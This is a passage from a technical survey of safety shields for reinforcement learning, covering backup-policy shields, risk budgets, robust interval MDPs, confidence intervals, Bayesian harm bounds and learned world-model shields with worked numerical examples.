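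A backup policy does the same job without a list of safe states. In model predictive shielding, which Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues extend in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the designer supplies a simple policy such as braking to a halt. A state is recoverable if this policy brings the agent to a safe resting state within a fixed number of steps. Before each action, the shield does the following:

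1. It simulates the proposed action.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy.
3. If the backup policy succeeds, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over for this step.

An agent that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because at each step either the shield has confirmed that the next state is recoverable or the agent follows a backup path that leads to rest. A short simulation therefore guarantees safety for a run of any length, but the proof assumes that every action has exactly one possible outcome.

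Backup policies tend to be overcautious. For example, a robot that brakes in front of an obstacle is safe but makes no progress. Banerjee and colleagues add a planner that looks for a better alternative, such as steering around the obstacle, and considers only recoverable states. In 13 test environments, their shield intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, and the agents earned 29% more reward. The planner also uses a learned estimate of reward beyond its horizon, but the safety guarantee does not depend on this estimate.

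The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* by Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) gets its safety guarantee entirely from a safety controller that the designer supplies. For each state, the controller lists allowed actions, and every possible outcome of those actions leads to a state that also has an allowed action. The shield looks several steps ahead only to find the most rewarding safe path. In small grid worlds, a short horizon was often enough to find it. When the horizon is too short, the agent loses reward but remains safe.

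Another way to account for later danger is to add an estimate of it at the horizon. The backward recursion normally starts from 0 in every safe state, as if nothing could go wrong after step k. If it starts instead from an upper bound on the remaining risk, it gives upper bounds on the risk of the whole run. For the robot, the remaining risk is 0.2 in each of the three cells. Starting from these values, even a one-step check gives 0.2 for the short route and blocks it.

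*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to systems with continuous states and random noise. Gaussian disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so no controller can guarantee that the system stays within a bounded region, and small risks accumulate over time. Wang and colleagues compute the long-term probability of safety in advance for each state. The controller then evaluates only the immediate future and restricts how this probability may change. They distinguish the probability of staying safe under the current controller from the best probability that any controller could achieve. The same distinction separates the bounds of 40.1% and 99.4%.

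The designers still have to do the slow calculation, but they can do it before the run. It requires a model of the long-run dynamics, and if the estimate of later risk is too low, the shield allows actions that are too risky.

Later danger is also not a problem if the run ends within k steps, because one check of the agent's actual policy then covers the whole run and the total risk is at most e.

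But none of these conditions alone prevents a shield from granting a new allowance of p at every step. In the example with four states and a limit of 0.1, a four-step check covers the whole run and the harmless action is always available as a backup, yet an agent that takes the risky action each time has a total risk of 0.34. A backup policy is enough in a deterministic system because p is 0 there, which leaves no allowance to renew. When p is above 0, the designer must also make the agent follow the continuation that passed the check, or carry a risk budget from step to step. Wang and colleagues address the accumulation of risk by constraining the change in the long-term probability.

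### The defence of short horizons

Defenders of short horizons can reply that danger usually becomes visible soon after it becomes unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian, where the driver never needs to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop.

They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but every sequence of actions from it leads to a violation. They then assume that, for some number H*, the violation always comes within H* steps of an irrecoverable state. Under this assumption, if the agent can find a sequence of actions that stays safe for H* steps, its current state is not irrecoverable, and it can stay safe forever. This check does not require a backup policy.

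The main theory covers deterministic systems. If the floor on the short route always gave way, the first cell would be irrecoverable and H* would be 3, so a check from the start would need four steps, one to enter the cell and three more. If the floor gives way with probability 0.2, no cell is irrecoverable, because the robot usually gets through, and the assumption gives no information about the risk.

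The assumption also matters for agents that learn from penalties. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a penalty must be for the best policy to avoid every violation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent discounts them by 1% per step, and it receives the penalty at every step after a violation. The penalty must then exceed 0.11 if H* is 10, 1.7 if H* is 100, and about 23,000 if H* is 1,000.

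A second reply, which Jansen and colleagues also make, is that a learned model's errors accumulate over a long horizon. On four simulated walking robots, Thomas and colleagues used ten-step predictions, which worked slightly better than five-step ones. Their agents had far fewer violations than agents trained with several established methods, and earned similar rewards. They advise choosing a horizon longer than H*, but the designer usually does not know H*, and extending the horizon as a precaution lets more model error accumulate.

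The gravity experiment partly supports this reply. With a shield that used a 100-step horizon and the true probabilities, the agent earned an average reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. With the learned model, a similar share of episodes, 4.0%, were unsafe, but the average reward was only 8.27. The learned model used intervals and their worst case, so its uncertainty reduced the reward. This is a reason to improve the model or accept less reward, but it does not make the six-step check safe, since 47.1% of episodes were unsafe with that horizon.

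Scarbro and colleagues reply to the problem of dead ends that, in practice, many systems can abort or hand control to a person when the shield allows no action, so getting stuck serves as an early warning. This works for an aircraft on a taxiway, which can stop. But aborting or handing over control is a backup policy, and the warning has to come while that policy can still succeed. A robot is safe if it can wait in the first cell for someone to fetch it, but not if it is on a moving walkway.

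Many endless runs are certain to violate the specification eventually, which is a good reason to choose a finite N, but N can be longer than k.

The strongest argument for short horizons is that the bounds describe the worst agent a shield would permit, and real agents often do much better. In three of the five environments, agents were about as safe with a six-step check as with a 200-step one. But the other two environments reward the agent for entering dangerous areas, and an agent trained to maximise reward will take whatever risk the shield allows.

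### Settling a particular case

For a given model and shield, a designer can calculate whether a short-horizon bound keeps long-run risk within the limit. The designer first deletes every action that the shield blocks, applying its fallback rule where necessary. The N-step recursion, taking the maximum over the remaining actions, then gives the highest total risk that any agent could have under the shield. If this is within the limit for the whole run, the short horizon is adequate. If the agent's policy is already fixed, the designer can instead calculate that policy's N-step risk, which may be much lower. The same method gives the probability of reaching a state with no acceptable action, which Scarbro and colleagues recommend measuring before deployment.

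In a deterministic system, the designer can also find H* by counting the rounds in which the construction of an absolute shield marks new states beyond the unsafe ones.

If the model is too large for these calculations, the remaining option is to simulate complete runs of N steps with the actual agent and shield, and count violations and stuck states separately. If the simulator is accurate and the policy is fixed, 59 independent runs without a violation are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk of violation per run is below 5%.

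Lengthening the horizon a little to see whether the results change can be misleading. In crossroads, horizons of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 75 steps all give the same reward and the same 40.1%.

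## The case for guarding against every model the data allow

A budget shield can exceed its limit if the model's probability of a danger is too low, as it often is when the model is learned from data. Suppose the designers do not know how often the floor gives way on the robot's short route. They send test robots across it 100 times and use the observed frequency in the model. In nearly half of all such experiments, the observed frequency is below the true probability, and an agent that uses its whole budget then exceeds the limit. More crossings per experiment make the excess smaller but hardly less frequent. If there are several routes, a reward-seeking agent also tends to favour those whose risk the designers have underestimated, because the shield allows them more often.

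The third position is that a guarantee must hold for every model consistent with the data. The designers replace each estimated probability with a range of possible values, which produces a robust MDP. A robust MDP has a set of possible distributions for each state and action, and the designers judge every policy by assuming the worst distribution in each set.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose the designers try an action n times in the same state and count how often each outcome occurs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of an outcome differs from its true probability by at most

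√( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

except with probability α, the permitted error probability. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, apply this to a die that may be loaded. If a face does not come up in five throws and α is 0.1, its probability lies between 0 and 0.55.

Narrow intervals need far more data. For a half-width of 0.01 with α = 0.00001, n must be ln(200,000) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 61,000 samples of a single state-action pair. A half-width of 0.001 would take a hundred times as many.

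The error probability α of each interval has to be so small because one wrong interval can invalidate the whole analysis. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of M intervals is wrong is at most M · α. In a model with 5,000 transitions, α = 0.00001 therefore gives 95% confidence that all the intervals are right. The number of samples required depends on α only through a logarithm, so a model with a thousand times as many transitions needs only 57% more samples per state-action pair for the same confidence.

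Hoeffding's half-width is the same whatever the observed frequency, so it has to be large enough for the least favourable case, a probability near one half. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. If an outcome occurred j times in n trials, the upper end of the interval is the probability at which a count of j or fewer would have a chance of α/2, and the lower end is the probability at which a count of j or more would have a chance of α/2. If j is 0, the lower end is 0, and if j is n, the upper end is 1. The table compares the two methods for 1,000 crossings and α = 0.00001.

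| Falls observed | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.122 to 0.278 | 0.148 to 0.260 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.088 | 0.002 to 0.032 |

The improvement is largest for rare outcomes, and accidents are usually rare. Meggendorfer and colleagues also use what the designers know about the model's structure. For example, an action with only one possible outcome needs no interval and no share of the permitted error. Together, these improvements reduced the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude.

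### Checking again after more data

These intervals are valid for a number of samples fixed in advance, but designers often compute a bound, find it too loose, and collect more data until it is tight enough. Kueffner and colleagues liken this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. They prove that, for common types of interval, someone who decides when to stop by looking at the data can be certain to end with an interval that excludes the true value. Most earlier methods for learning MDPs in rounds allowed the full permitted error probability in every round, which invalidates their proofs.

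Shield designers can fall into this trap, because a designer who cannot build a shield from the first batch of data will naturally collect more and try again.

One valid but wasteful remedy is to divide the permitted error among the rounds, for instance half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences instead. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, and with the stated probability all of these intervals contain the true value. It is less wasteful because it accounts for the fact that each round includes the data from earlier rounds. In their tests, the new tool needed on average one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

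### The robust recursion

The recursion for a known MDP takes a minimum over the agent's actions. The robust version adds an adversary, who picks the worst distribution from the set 𝒫(s, a) for each state and action:

x(s) = min over a of max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · x(s′)

As before, x(s) is 1 in unsafe states.

Suppose a robot can take a new passage that the designers have rarely tested. It may fall there, reach the goal, or end up in the slippery hall, where its risk is 0.5.

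| Outcome | Risk from there | Interval | Point estimate | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 1 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Slippery hall | 0.5 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Goal | 0 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The adversary first gives each outcome its lowest possible probability. These add up to 0.81, and the adversary distributes the remaining 0.19 starting with the most dangerous outcomes. It adds 0.03 to the fall and 0.10 to the hall, which brings both to their upper limits, and gives the last 0.06 to the goal. The worst-case risk is 0.04 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.14, compared with 0.095 for the point estimates.

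Suppose there is also an old passage, which the designers have tested thoroughly. Its estimated risk is 0.10 and its worst-case risk is 0.11. The new passage is safer by the point estimates, but the robust recursion selects the old one.

A program repeats this step for all states until the values converge. Each step takes little more than sorting the outcomes by risk, and PRISM and Storm both support this calculation. It is simple because the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. If the sets were linked, so that one unknown quantity affected several states, finding the best policy would be NP-hard in general, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note.

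### What the guarantee covers

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine this recursion with risk budgets. The expected next budget must now stay within the current one even under the worst distribution in the set. They compute the intervals using the Clopper–Pearson formula and the union bound.

They prove that, with the chosen confidence, every policy the shield admits violates the safety formula with probability at most p in the true MDP. This is because if all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true MDP is one of the adversary's options, so it cannot be more dangerous than the worst option. The bound holds from the first training episode, however few samples the designers have, but they must know which transitions exist, or at least the smallest probability that any transition can have.

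The confidence level applies to the data, not to individual runs. Once we count the chance of misleading data, 95% confidence and p = 0.05 mean that the chance of a run ending in a violation could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%. Misleading data would also affect every robot that uses the shield. In the model with 5,000 transitions, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% takes only about 51% more samples by Hoeffding's formula.

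A second theorem bounds how much reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy in the true MDP. The loss shrinks as the intervals narrow. For undiscounted rewards, however, the bound depends on how long a run can take to settle into a safe or unsafe outcome. The general estimate for this time grows exponentially with the number of states, so in practice designers have to measure the loss.

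### Experiments with learned models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields in three environments with two variants each. In media streaming, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty without relying too much on a fast mode. In a gridworld, the agent collects rewards. It must avoid bombs in one variant, and in the other it must reach a medic within ten steps of touching one. The third environment is Pac-Man, and in one variant the agent's moves sometimes slip.

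A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, and the intervals had a joint confidence of 95%. The researchers compared two robust shields, one of which had a known transition graph, against two other shields, one that used point estimates and one that used the true probabilities.

The shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the safety threshold. The robust shields met the threshold. With few samples, they were much safer than required and earned lower rewards, but as the samples increased, their rewards approached those of the shield built from the true probabilities. Sometimes the researchers could not build a robust shield. In slippery Pac-Man, for example, small samples left the intervals so wide that no policy could meet the threshold in the worst case.

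These measurements can reveal large violations, but they are too few to confirm that a strict limit was met. Each evaluation used 15 episodes and each experiment three random seeds. Even after 45 episodes without a violation, the risk could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The limits were p = 0.05 in ordinary Pac-Man, 0.01 in the task with the medic and 0.5 in the other four. For the two strict limits, the case for the robust shields therefore depends on the proof.

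Sampling every state-action pair can also take a lot of data. The safety model for Pac-Man has 4,624 states, so 20,000 samples per pair come to more than 92 million simulated moves, even counting only one action per state. A simulator can provide this many, but the intervals then describe the simulator. The guarantee carries over to a real system only if the simulator is accurate.

### Shields from a fixed dataset

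Some designers have no simulator and are not allowed to experiment, so they must rely on records of how the system behaved under an earlier policy. Methods for "safe policy improvement" learn a better policy from these records, where "safe" means that the new policy is unlikely to earn much less reward than the old one. One common method copies the old policy's choices where the records are sparse, even if those choices were dangerous.

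In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) add a shield built from the same records. They assume that the transition graph is known, compute intervals with Hoeffding's formula and the union bound, and run the robust recursion. The shield stops both the old policy and the learning algorithm from choosing any action after which the worst-case risk cannot stay within p.

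Their theorem guarantees, with 90% confidence in the experiments, that each action the shield allows leaves the agent some way to keep its future risk within p in the true MDP. This guarantee is weaker than the one for budget shields because it ignores risks the agent has already taken. The theorem also assumes that every state has an acceptable action, so in practice the shield needs a fallback rule for states that have none.

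Hoeffding's inequality applies to intervals centred on the observed frequency, but in their implementation Galesloot and colleagues centre the intervals on an estimate that a prior pulls towards equal probabilities. With few samples, the true confidence can therefore be lower than stated.

The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, with p = 0.01 in a Pac-Man maze of about 118,000 states and p = 0.2 in the others. With little data, the shielded methods received more reward on average than the unshielded ones, and the advantage was usually larger in the worst 1% of runs. In Pac-Man, at every dataset size, even the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. The experiments give only indirect evidence about safety because the researchers inferred unsafe behaviour from negative rewards.

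In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. With small datasets, neither the shielded nor the unshielded policies reached the goal, but only the unshielded ones fell into the holes. With large datasets, the shielded policies performed about as well as the unshielded ones.

In some benchmarks, the shielded version of the old policy got worse as the dataset grew. With small datasets, the wide intervals had the same effect as a stricter threshold. More data narrowed the intervals, which lowered the worst-case risks and let more actions pass the fixed threshold.

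### Learned continuous dynamics

Counting outcomes is impossible if a system never returns to exactly the same state. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, consider systems whose next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. They assume the noise is bounded and the function is smooth to a known degree. Deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with Gaussian process regression, can then predict the next state with a known error bound.

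The researchers then divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state of an interval MDP. The intervals cover the prediction error, the noise and the differences between points in the same cell. Where possible, their shield keeps deleting actions until every policy using the remaining ones has a worst-case risk below p. This is stricter than requiring only that some safe continuation exists, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such shields sound but overly conservative.

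The researchers tested the method with p = 0.05 on a two-dimensional system, simulating a million random starts for 1,000 steps each, and saw no violation. They also tested it on an Earth-observing satellite, using 125,000 data points for each mode of operation and more than 51,000 cells. Computing the interval MDP took 17 hours.

For the satellite, the specification covered only the next two steps. The shield could guarantee it in 59.6% of the cells, while in 20.4% no action was provably safe. In simulations with randomly chosen actions, all 1,000 satellites without a shield failed well before completing ten orbits, and all 1,000 with a shield survived. When the researchers required safety at all times, the algorithm found no safe action anywhere.

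### Cautious but plausible hypotheses

An interval MDP lets the adversary combine the worst value of every interval, even if no single explanation of the data would make them all true. A Bayesian approach compares complete explanations instead. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct. Following the majority of theories could mean ignoring the one that is right about a danger. Acting on the most alarming theory would be safe, but there may always be a theory that treats everything as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider only theories that are still plausible given the data, and use the highest probability of harm among those.

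Suppose there are four theories, each with a prior probability of 0.25. After some observations, their posterior probabilities are as follows.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.080 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.015 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.005 | 0.90 |

The average prediction, weighted by the posterior, is about 2%. To get a guaranteed bound, the guardrail goes through the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least c times the combined posterior of that theory and all those before it. If c is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory, however long the agent collects data. For δ = 0.05, c must be below 0.0125. With c = 0.01, the guardrail drops D and the bound on harm is 30%. For δ = 0.01, c must be below 0.0025,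 so D stays and the bound is 90%.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. On average, this quantity does not increase as data arrive, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its initial value is at most 1/20. Like a confidence sequence, the bound therefore remains valid under repeated checks. It does not require the Markov property or independent samples, but the true theory must have a prior probability above zero.

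Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. The payouts depend on a hidden vector of ten bits, so there are 1,024 possibilities. With c close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With c close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction.

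The theorem does not cover those useful values. With equal priors and δ = 0.05, c would have to be below about 0.00005, and for any c above roughly 0.001 the theorem gives no guarantee. The researchers list overcaution as the first open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

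Even a guardrail using the true probabilities often let the agent die if it allowed a 10% risk per action, because that risk accumulates over 25 steps.

Later proposals rely less on the worst case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that another system's action will cause harm and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the argument for such a predictor and bound the probability that training produces one that systematically understates harm. The predictor aims to match the posterior average, which would be 2% in the example, rather than the estimate from the most cautious plausible theory. They state that safety is therefore relative to the posterior, not to the true world, and leave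 open whether the data are sufficient to recognise the relevant hazards.

### The charge of excessive caution

Worst-case methods become much less cautious as data accumulate, although critics can point to satellites with no safe action and to agents that never reach their goal. Suppose the floor on the short route gives way in exactly a fifth of the test crossings, and the designers use a Clopper–Pearson interval with α = 0.00001. A robust budget shield with p = 0.05 then allows the following.

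| Test crossings | Upper bound on a fall | Probability of taking the short route | True total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 12% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 19% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 23% | 4.6% |
| Probability known | 0.20 | 25% | 5.0% |

After 1,000 crossings, the robot already has about three quarters of the freedom that full knowledge would allow.

Some of the caution also comes from crude statistics. On a 20-step patrol of the wet floor, for example, where a careful step leads to a fall with probability 0.001, the designers must show that each step's fall probability is at most about 0.0026 to keep the bound on total risk at 5%. If one in a thousand test steps ends in a fall, showing this requires about 2.5 million samples with Hoeffding's formula but about 17,000 with the Clopper–Pearson interval.

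Designers can also choose more carefully what to measure. If several cells have the same floor, designers can pool their counts, which narrows the intervals and stops the adversary from treating the cells as unrelated. Kueffner and colleagues direct sampling towards the parts of the model that affect the answer, instead of building an interval MDP of the whole model.

When no robust shield exists, the designers at least learn that their data do not yet support the limit they want. They can then collect more data, raise p openly or keep the system switched off. A shield based on point estimates does not give them this warning.

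But more data of the same kind will not always help. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that their satellite had no action that was safe for all time because the model included the speed of the reaction wheels but not their direction of spin. If so, the designers would need a more detailed description of the state, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

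## The case for acting on the best current estimate

Data about an action usually come from taking it, which a worst-case shield can prevent. Suppose a building has a new passage that is safe but that no robot has ever crossed. The interval for the probability of a fall there runs from 0 to 1, so a robust lookahead shield with p = 0.05 blocks the passage. The robot then collects no data about it, and the interval never narrows. With a Clopper–Pearson interval and α = 0.00001, the robot would need 238 crossings without a fall to bring the upper bound down to 0.05.

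*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, explains that such a shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one that nobody has tried often enough. Designers with an accurate simulator can try every action there first, but otherwise the data have to come from the real system. Supporters of the fourth position conclude that designers should build the best model they can from the current data, let the agent act on it, and update it as more data arrive.

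### Learning a model from recorded runs

Tappler and colleagues start with no model, so their first shield allows every action. They then repeat three steps:

1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes under the current shield, while a program records its actions and observations.
2. IOALERGIA, an algorithm that merges histories with similar futures into states, learns an MDP from all the records so far.
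3. A model checker computes the two-step risk of every action in this MDP, and the results define the next shield. It allows an action if its probability of staying safe is at least 95% of the best available action's.

The learned MDP has gaps wherever the agent has never tried an action. During training, the program treats such an action as changing nothing, so the shield lets the agent try it. For the final shield, the program instead treats the action as leading straight to a violation.

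Tappler and colleagues tested the method in 24 grids with pits and slippery tiles, in three layouts of eight sizes each. The observations for the safety model were the terrain type and the directions of any adjacent pits. In each grid, they trained agents with and without a shield 30 times, for 30,000 episodes each time.

In the "zigzag" layout, the direct path runs over slippery tiles beside the pits. The shield made no difference in the three smallest grids. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded ones took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes. In the second layout, where walls and pits block the shortest route, the shield also helped in the larger grids. In the third, where the pits are further from the best paths, it made hardly any difference at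 any size.

The paper plots violations as curves and gives no totals. Where shielded agents earned more reward, they also fell into pits less often. But in the largest zigzag grid, the number of falls still varied widely between repetitions at the end of training, possibly because some learned models lacked information relevant to safety. Early in training, agents in the larger zigzag grids fell into a pit in almost every episode. The learned shield cannot prevent these early falls, because it too must learn from violations.

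*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same conflict between caution and exploration. Its method also merges similar histories, but it models the environment as an opponent and ignores probabilities. The standard merging algorithm merges two histories unless the data contain a counterexample. With little data, this often made safe actions look unsafe, so the shield blocked exploration that the agent needed. The method therefore merges histories only when a long stretch of shared behaviour supports it, and its shield allows actions that the agent has never tried. The shield significantly reduced undesired events during training.

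### Simulating the future with a neural network

An agent that sees only camera images has no manageable list of states. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the MDP with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what follows each action. The paper uses DreamerV3, which compresses images into a short numerical description and predicts how that description will change. Goodall and Belardinelli also train the network to predict violations, using states labelled by an expert. Inside the model, they train a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise predicted violations.

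Before each action, the shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each, in which the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the task policy. If at least 99% of these futures are free of violations, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The designers tolerate a risk of 10% but reserve 9 percentage points for errors in the estimate. Unlike the lookahead shields described earlier, this one checks the task policy. It does not check the backup policy, which can protect the agent only after learning to do so.

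Hoeffding's inequality, which earlier gave the width of the intervals, also gives the number of futures. To estimate the probability of staying safe to within ε, except with probability α, the shield needs m independent futures, where

m = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, m is ln 40 / 0.005, which rounds up to 738. This number does not depend on the size of the model or the length of the futures.

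This calculation assumes that the simulated futures come from the true system. When the model is learned, Goodall and Belardinelli reserve half of the permitted error ε for the model's inaccuracy. That leaves half for sampling, so the shield needs four times as many futures, or 2,952. By the same formula, their setting of 512 futures with ε = 0.09 gives a confidence of only about 75%.

A trained network called a critic lets the shield look beyond 15 steps without longer simulations. The critic estimates the cost of future violations under the task policy, where a violation has a fixed cost C, discounted by how far away it is. Training treats the first violation as the end of the run, so the estimate should not exceed C. The shield adds the critic's estimate for the last simulated state to the cost of the simulated steps, and counts the future as safe if the total is less than the discounted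 cost of a violation on step 30. To avoid excessive caution, the shield uses two critics and takes the lower estimate.

This test is lenient because the critic estimates an average. Suppose C is 1 and the discount is 1% per step, so the discounted value of a violation on step 30 is 0.99²⁹, or about 0.75. If a simulated future ends in a state from which a violation has probability 0.5, an accurate critic returns at most 0.5, which is below 0.75, and the shield counts that future as safe. Beyond step 15, the shield therefore responds only to dangers that are very likely.

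The table shows violations during 10 million steps of training on five Atari games. The third column is for a version of DreamerV3 that penalises violations but has no shield.

| Game | DreamerV3 alone | With penalties | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
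| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shielded agent's best scores were similar to or higher than those of the other two, probably because avoiding violations also helps win these games. Each figure comes from a single training run. In Enduro, an unshielded agent using Rainbow, an older method, had only 108,000 violations.

Reward and safety conflict more in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals without entering hazardous areas. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) found that the original method gave erratic results there. They suspect that the two policies were counteracting each other, with the task policy steering through a hazard and the backup policy braking. They therefore also penalised the task policy for predicted violations. The table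 compares the simplest version of this method with DreamerV3 trained with penalties alone, averaged over five runs.

| Task and training steps | Violations with shield | Violations with penalties alone | Reward with shield | Reward with penalties alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

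The shield reduced violations by 43% to 63%, but the agents earned less reward. This version of the shield became unstable when training on PointGoal1 was extended to 10 million steps. A version with a more elaborate penalty, adapted from probabilistic logic shields, earned almost as much reward as the unshielded agent (19.5 against 19.7) and had 17,049 violations instead of 46,153.

### How model error accumulates

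More simulated futures reduce the sampling error, but the model's own error remains, and its effect can grow with the horizon. Total variation measures the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose that the policy is fixed and that, in every state, the model's distribution over next states is within h of the true one. The k-step violation probability is then off by at most kh, for the following reason:

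1. Start the real system and the model in the same state. One can draw their next states jointly, each with its correct probabilities, so that they differ with probability at most h.
2. While the two are still in the same state, the same holds for the next step. The probability that they have separated within k steps is therefore at most kh.
3. If they have not separated, either both runs contain a violation or neither does. The two violation probabilities can therefore differ by at most kh.

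With h = 0.01, the error is at most 0.1 over 10 steps. Over 100 steps the bound is 1, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A slightly sharper bound, 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ, still allows an error of 0.63. An error this large can occur if, for example, a floor gives way with probability 0.01 at each step and the model has no such transition. The true risk over 100 steps is then 63%, but the robot never falls in simulation, however many runs are made.

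The bound holds for every fixed policy, so it also applies to the lowest achievable risk, which lookahead shields use.

The proof in Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 paper uses a bound of kh/2, which is too small because the error in the floor example is almost kh when kh is small. To keep the model's share of the error within ε/2, h must therefore be at most ε/(2k), half the limit they set. For ε = 0.05 and a horizon of 30 steps, h can be at most about 0.0008. Their formula for models learned by counting then requires about 150 million trials of each action in each state, even with only four actions and four possible next states.

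Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) call it a strong assumption that the model is accurate in every state, and suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough. But a working shield keeps the agent away from many of those states, so the model gets little data about them. Many errors don't affect the risk estimate, however. A model that confuses two equally safe rooms may have a large h and still give the correct risk.

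Some later work returns to explicit MDPs. Goodall and Belardinelli worked with Hamel-De le Court on the 2025 budget shield, which comes with a proof but needs a known model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, including Belardinelli, also developed a robust version that learns its intervals from a simulator before the agent starts training. Brorholt and colleagues also use an explicit MDP, but their agent learns its task and safety model at the same time.

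### Updating the shield while the agent learns

In the adaptive loop of Brorholt and colleagues, the designers know the transition graph but not the probabilities. A program counts the agent's transitions and updates the model after every 1,000 episodes. PRISM then computes a new lookahead shield with p = 0.05 and k = 100. The shield's fallback rule allows actions within 0.01 of the safest.

On 95% of steps, the agent takes the best action that the shield allows. On the other 5%, it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. In tests that limited these random choices to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found an acceptable route. It then missed better routes in gravity and in "antlion", where the agent has to get past a predator. But random choices from all actions weaken the protection during training. In a 100-step episode,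 the agent has a 99.4% chance of making at least one such choice.

The comparison covered five ways of estimating the risk. One is a point estimate with a prior that treats every possible outcome as if the agent had already seen it nine times. The other four use either PAC intervals, which come from Hoeffding's inequality, or linearly updating intervals (LUI), which start wide and narrow faster but have no guarantee. With either kind of interval, the shield can be pessimistic and use the worst case, or optimistic and use the best case. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the pessimistic shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

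Suppose a robot crosses a passage that can lead only to a fall or to the goal, and it never falls. The table shows how soon each estimate of the fall probability meets a limit of 0.05, assuming the intervals initially span almost 0 to 1.

| Estimate | Value before any data | Crossings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate with prior | 0.5 | 162 |
| Upper end of LUI | 1 | 190 |
| Upper end of Hoeffding interval, α = 0.00001 | 1 | 2,442 |
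| Lower end of either interval | almost 0 | 0 |

An agent that uses a point estimate can therefore be nearly as cautious about an unfamiliar action as one that uses a pessimistic interval. In antlion, the agent with the point estimate hardly left the area around its starting position, while the agents with pessimistic intervals found narrow paths to the goal. The fallback rule may explain this difference. Before there are data, pessimistic intervals can make almost all actions look equally bad, and the rule then allows almost all of them. The point estimate ranks the actions, so the rule allows only those that look safest, which may keep the agent far from both the predator and the goal.

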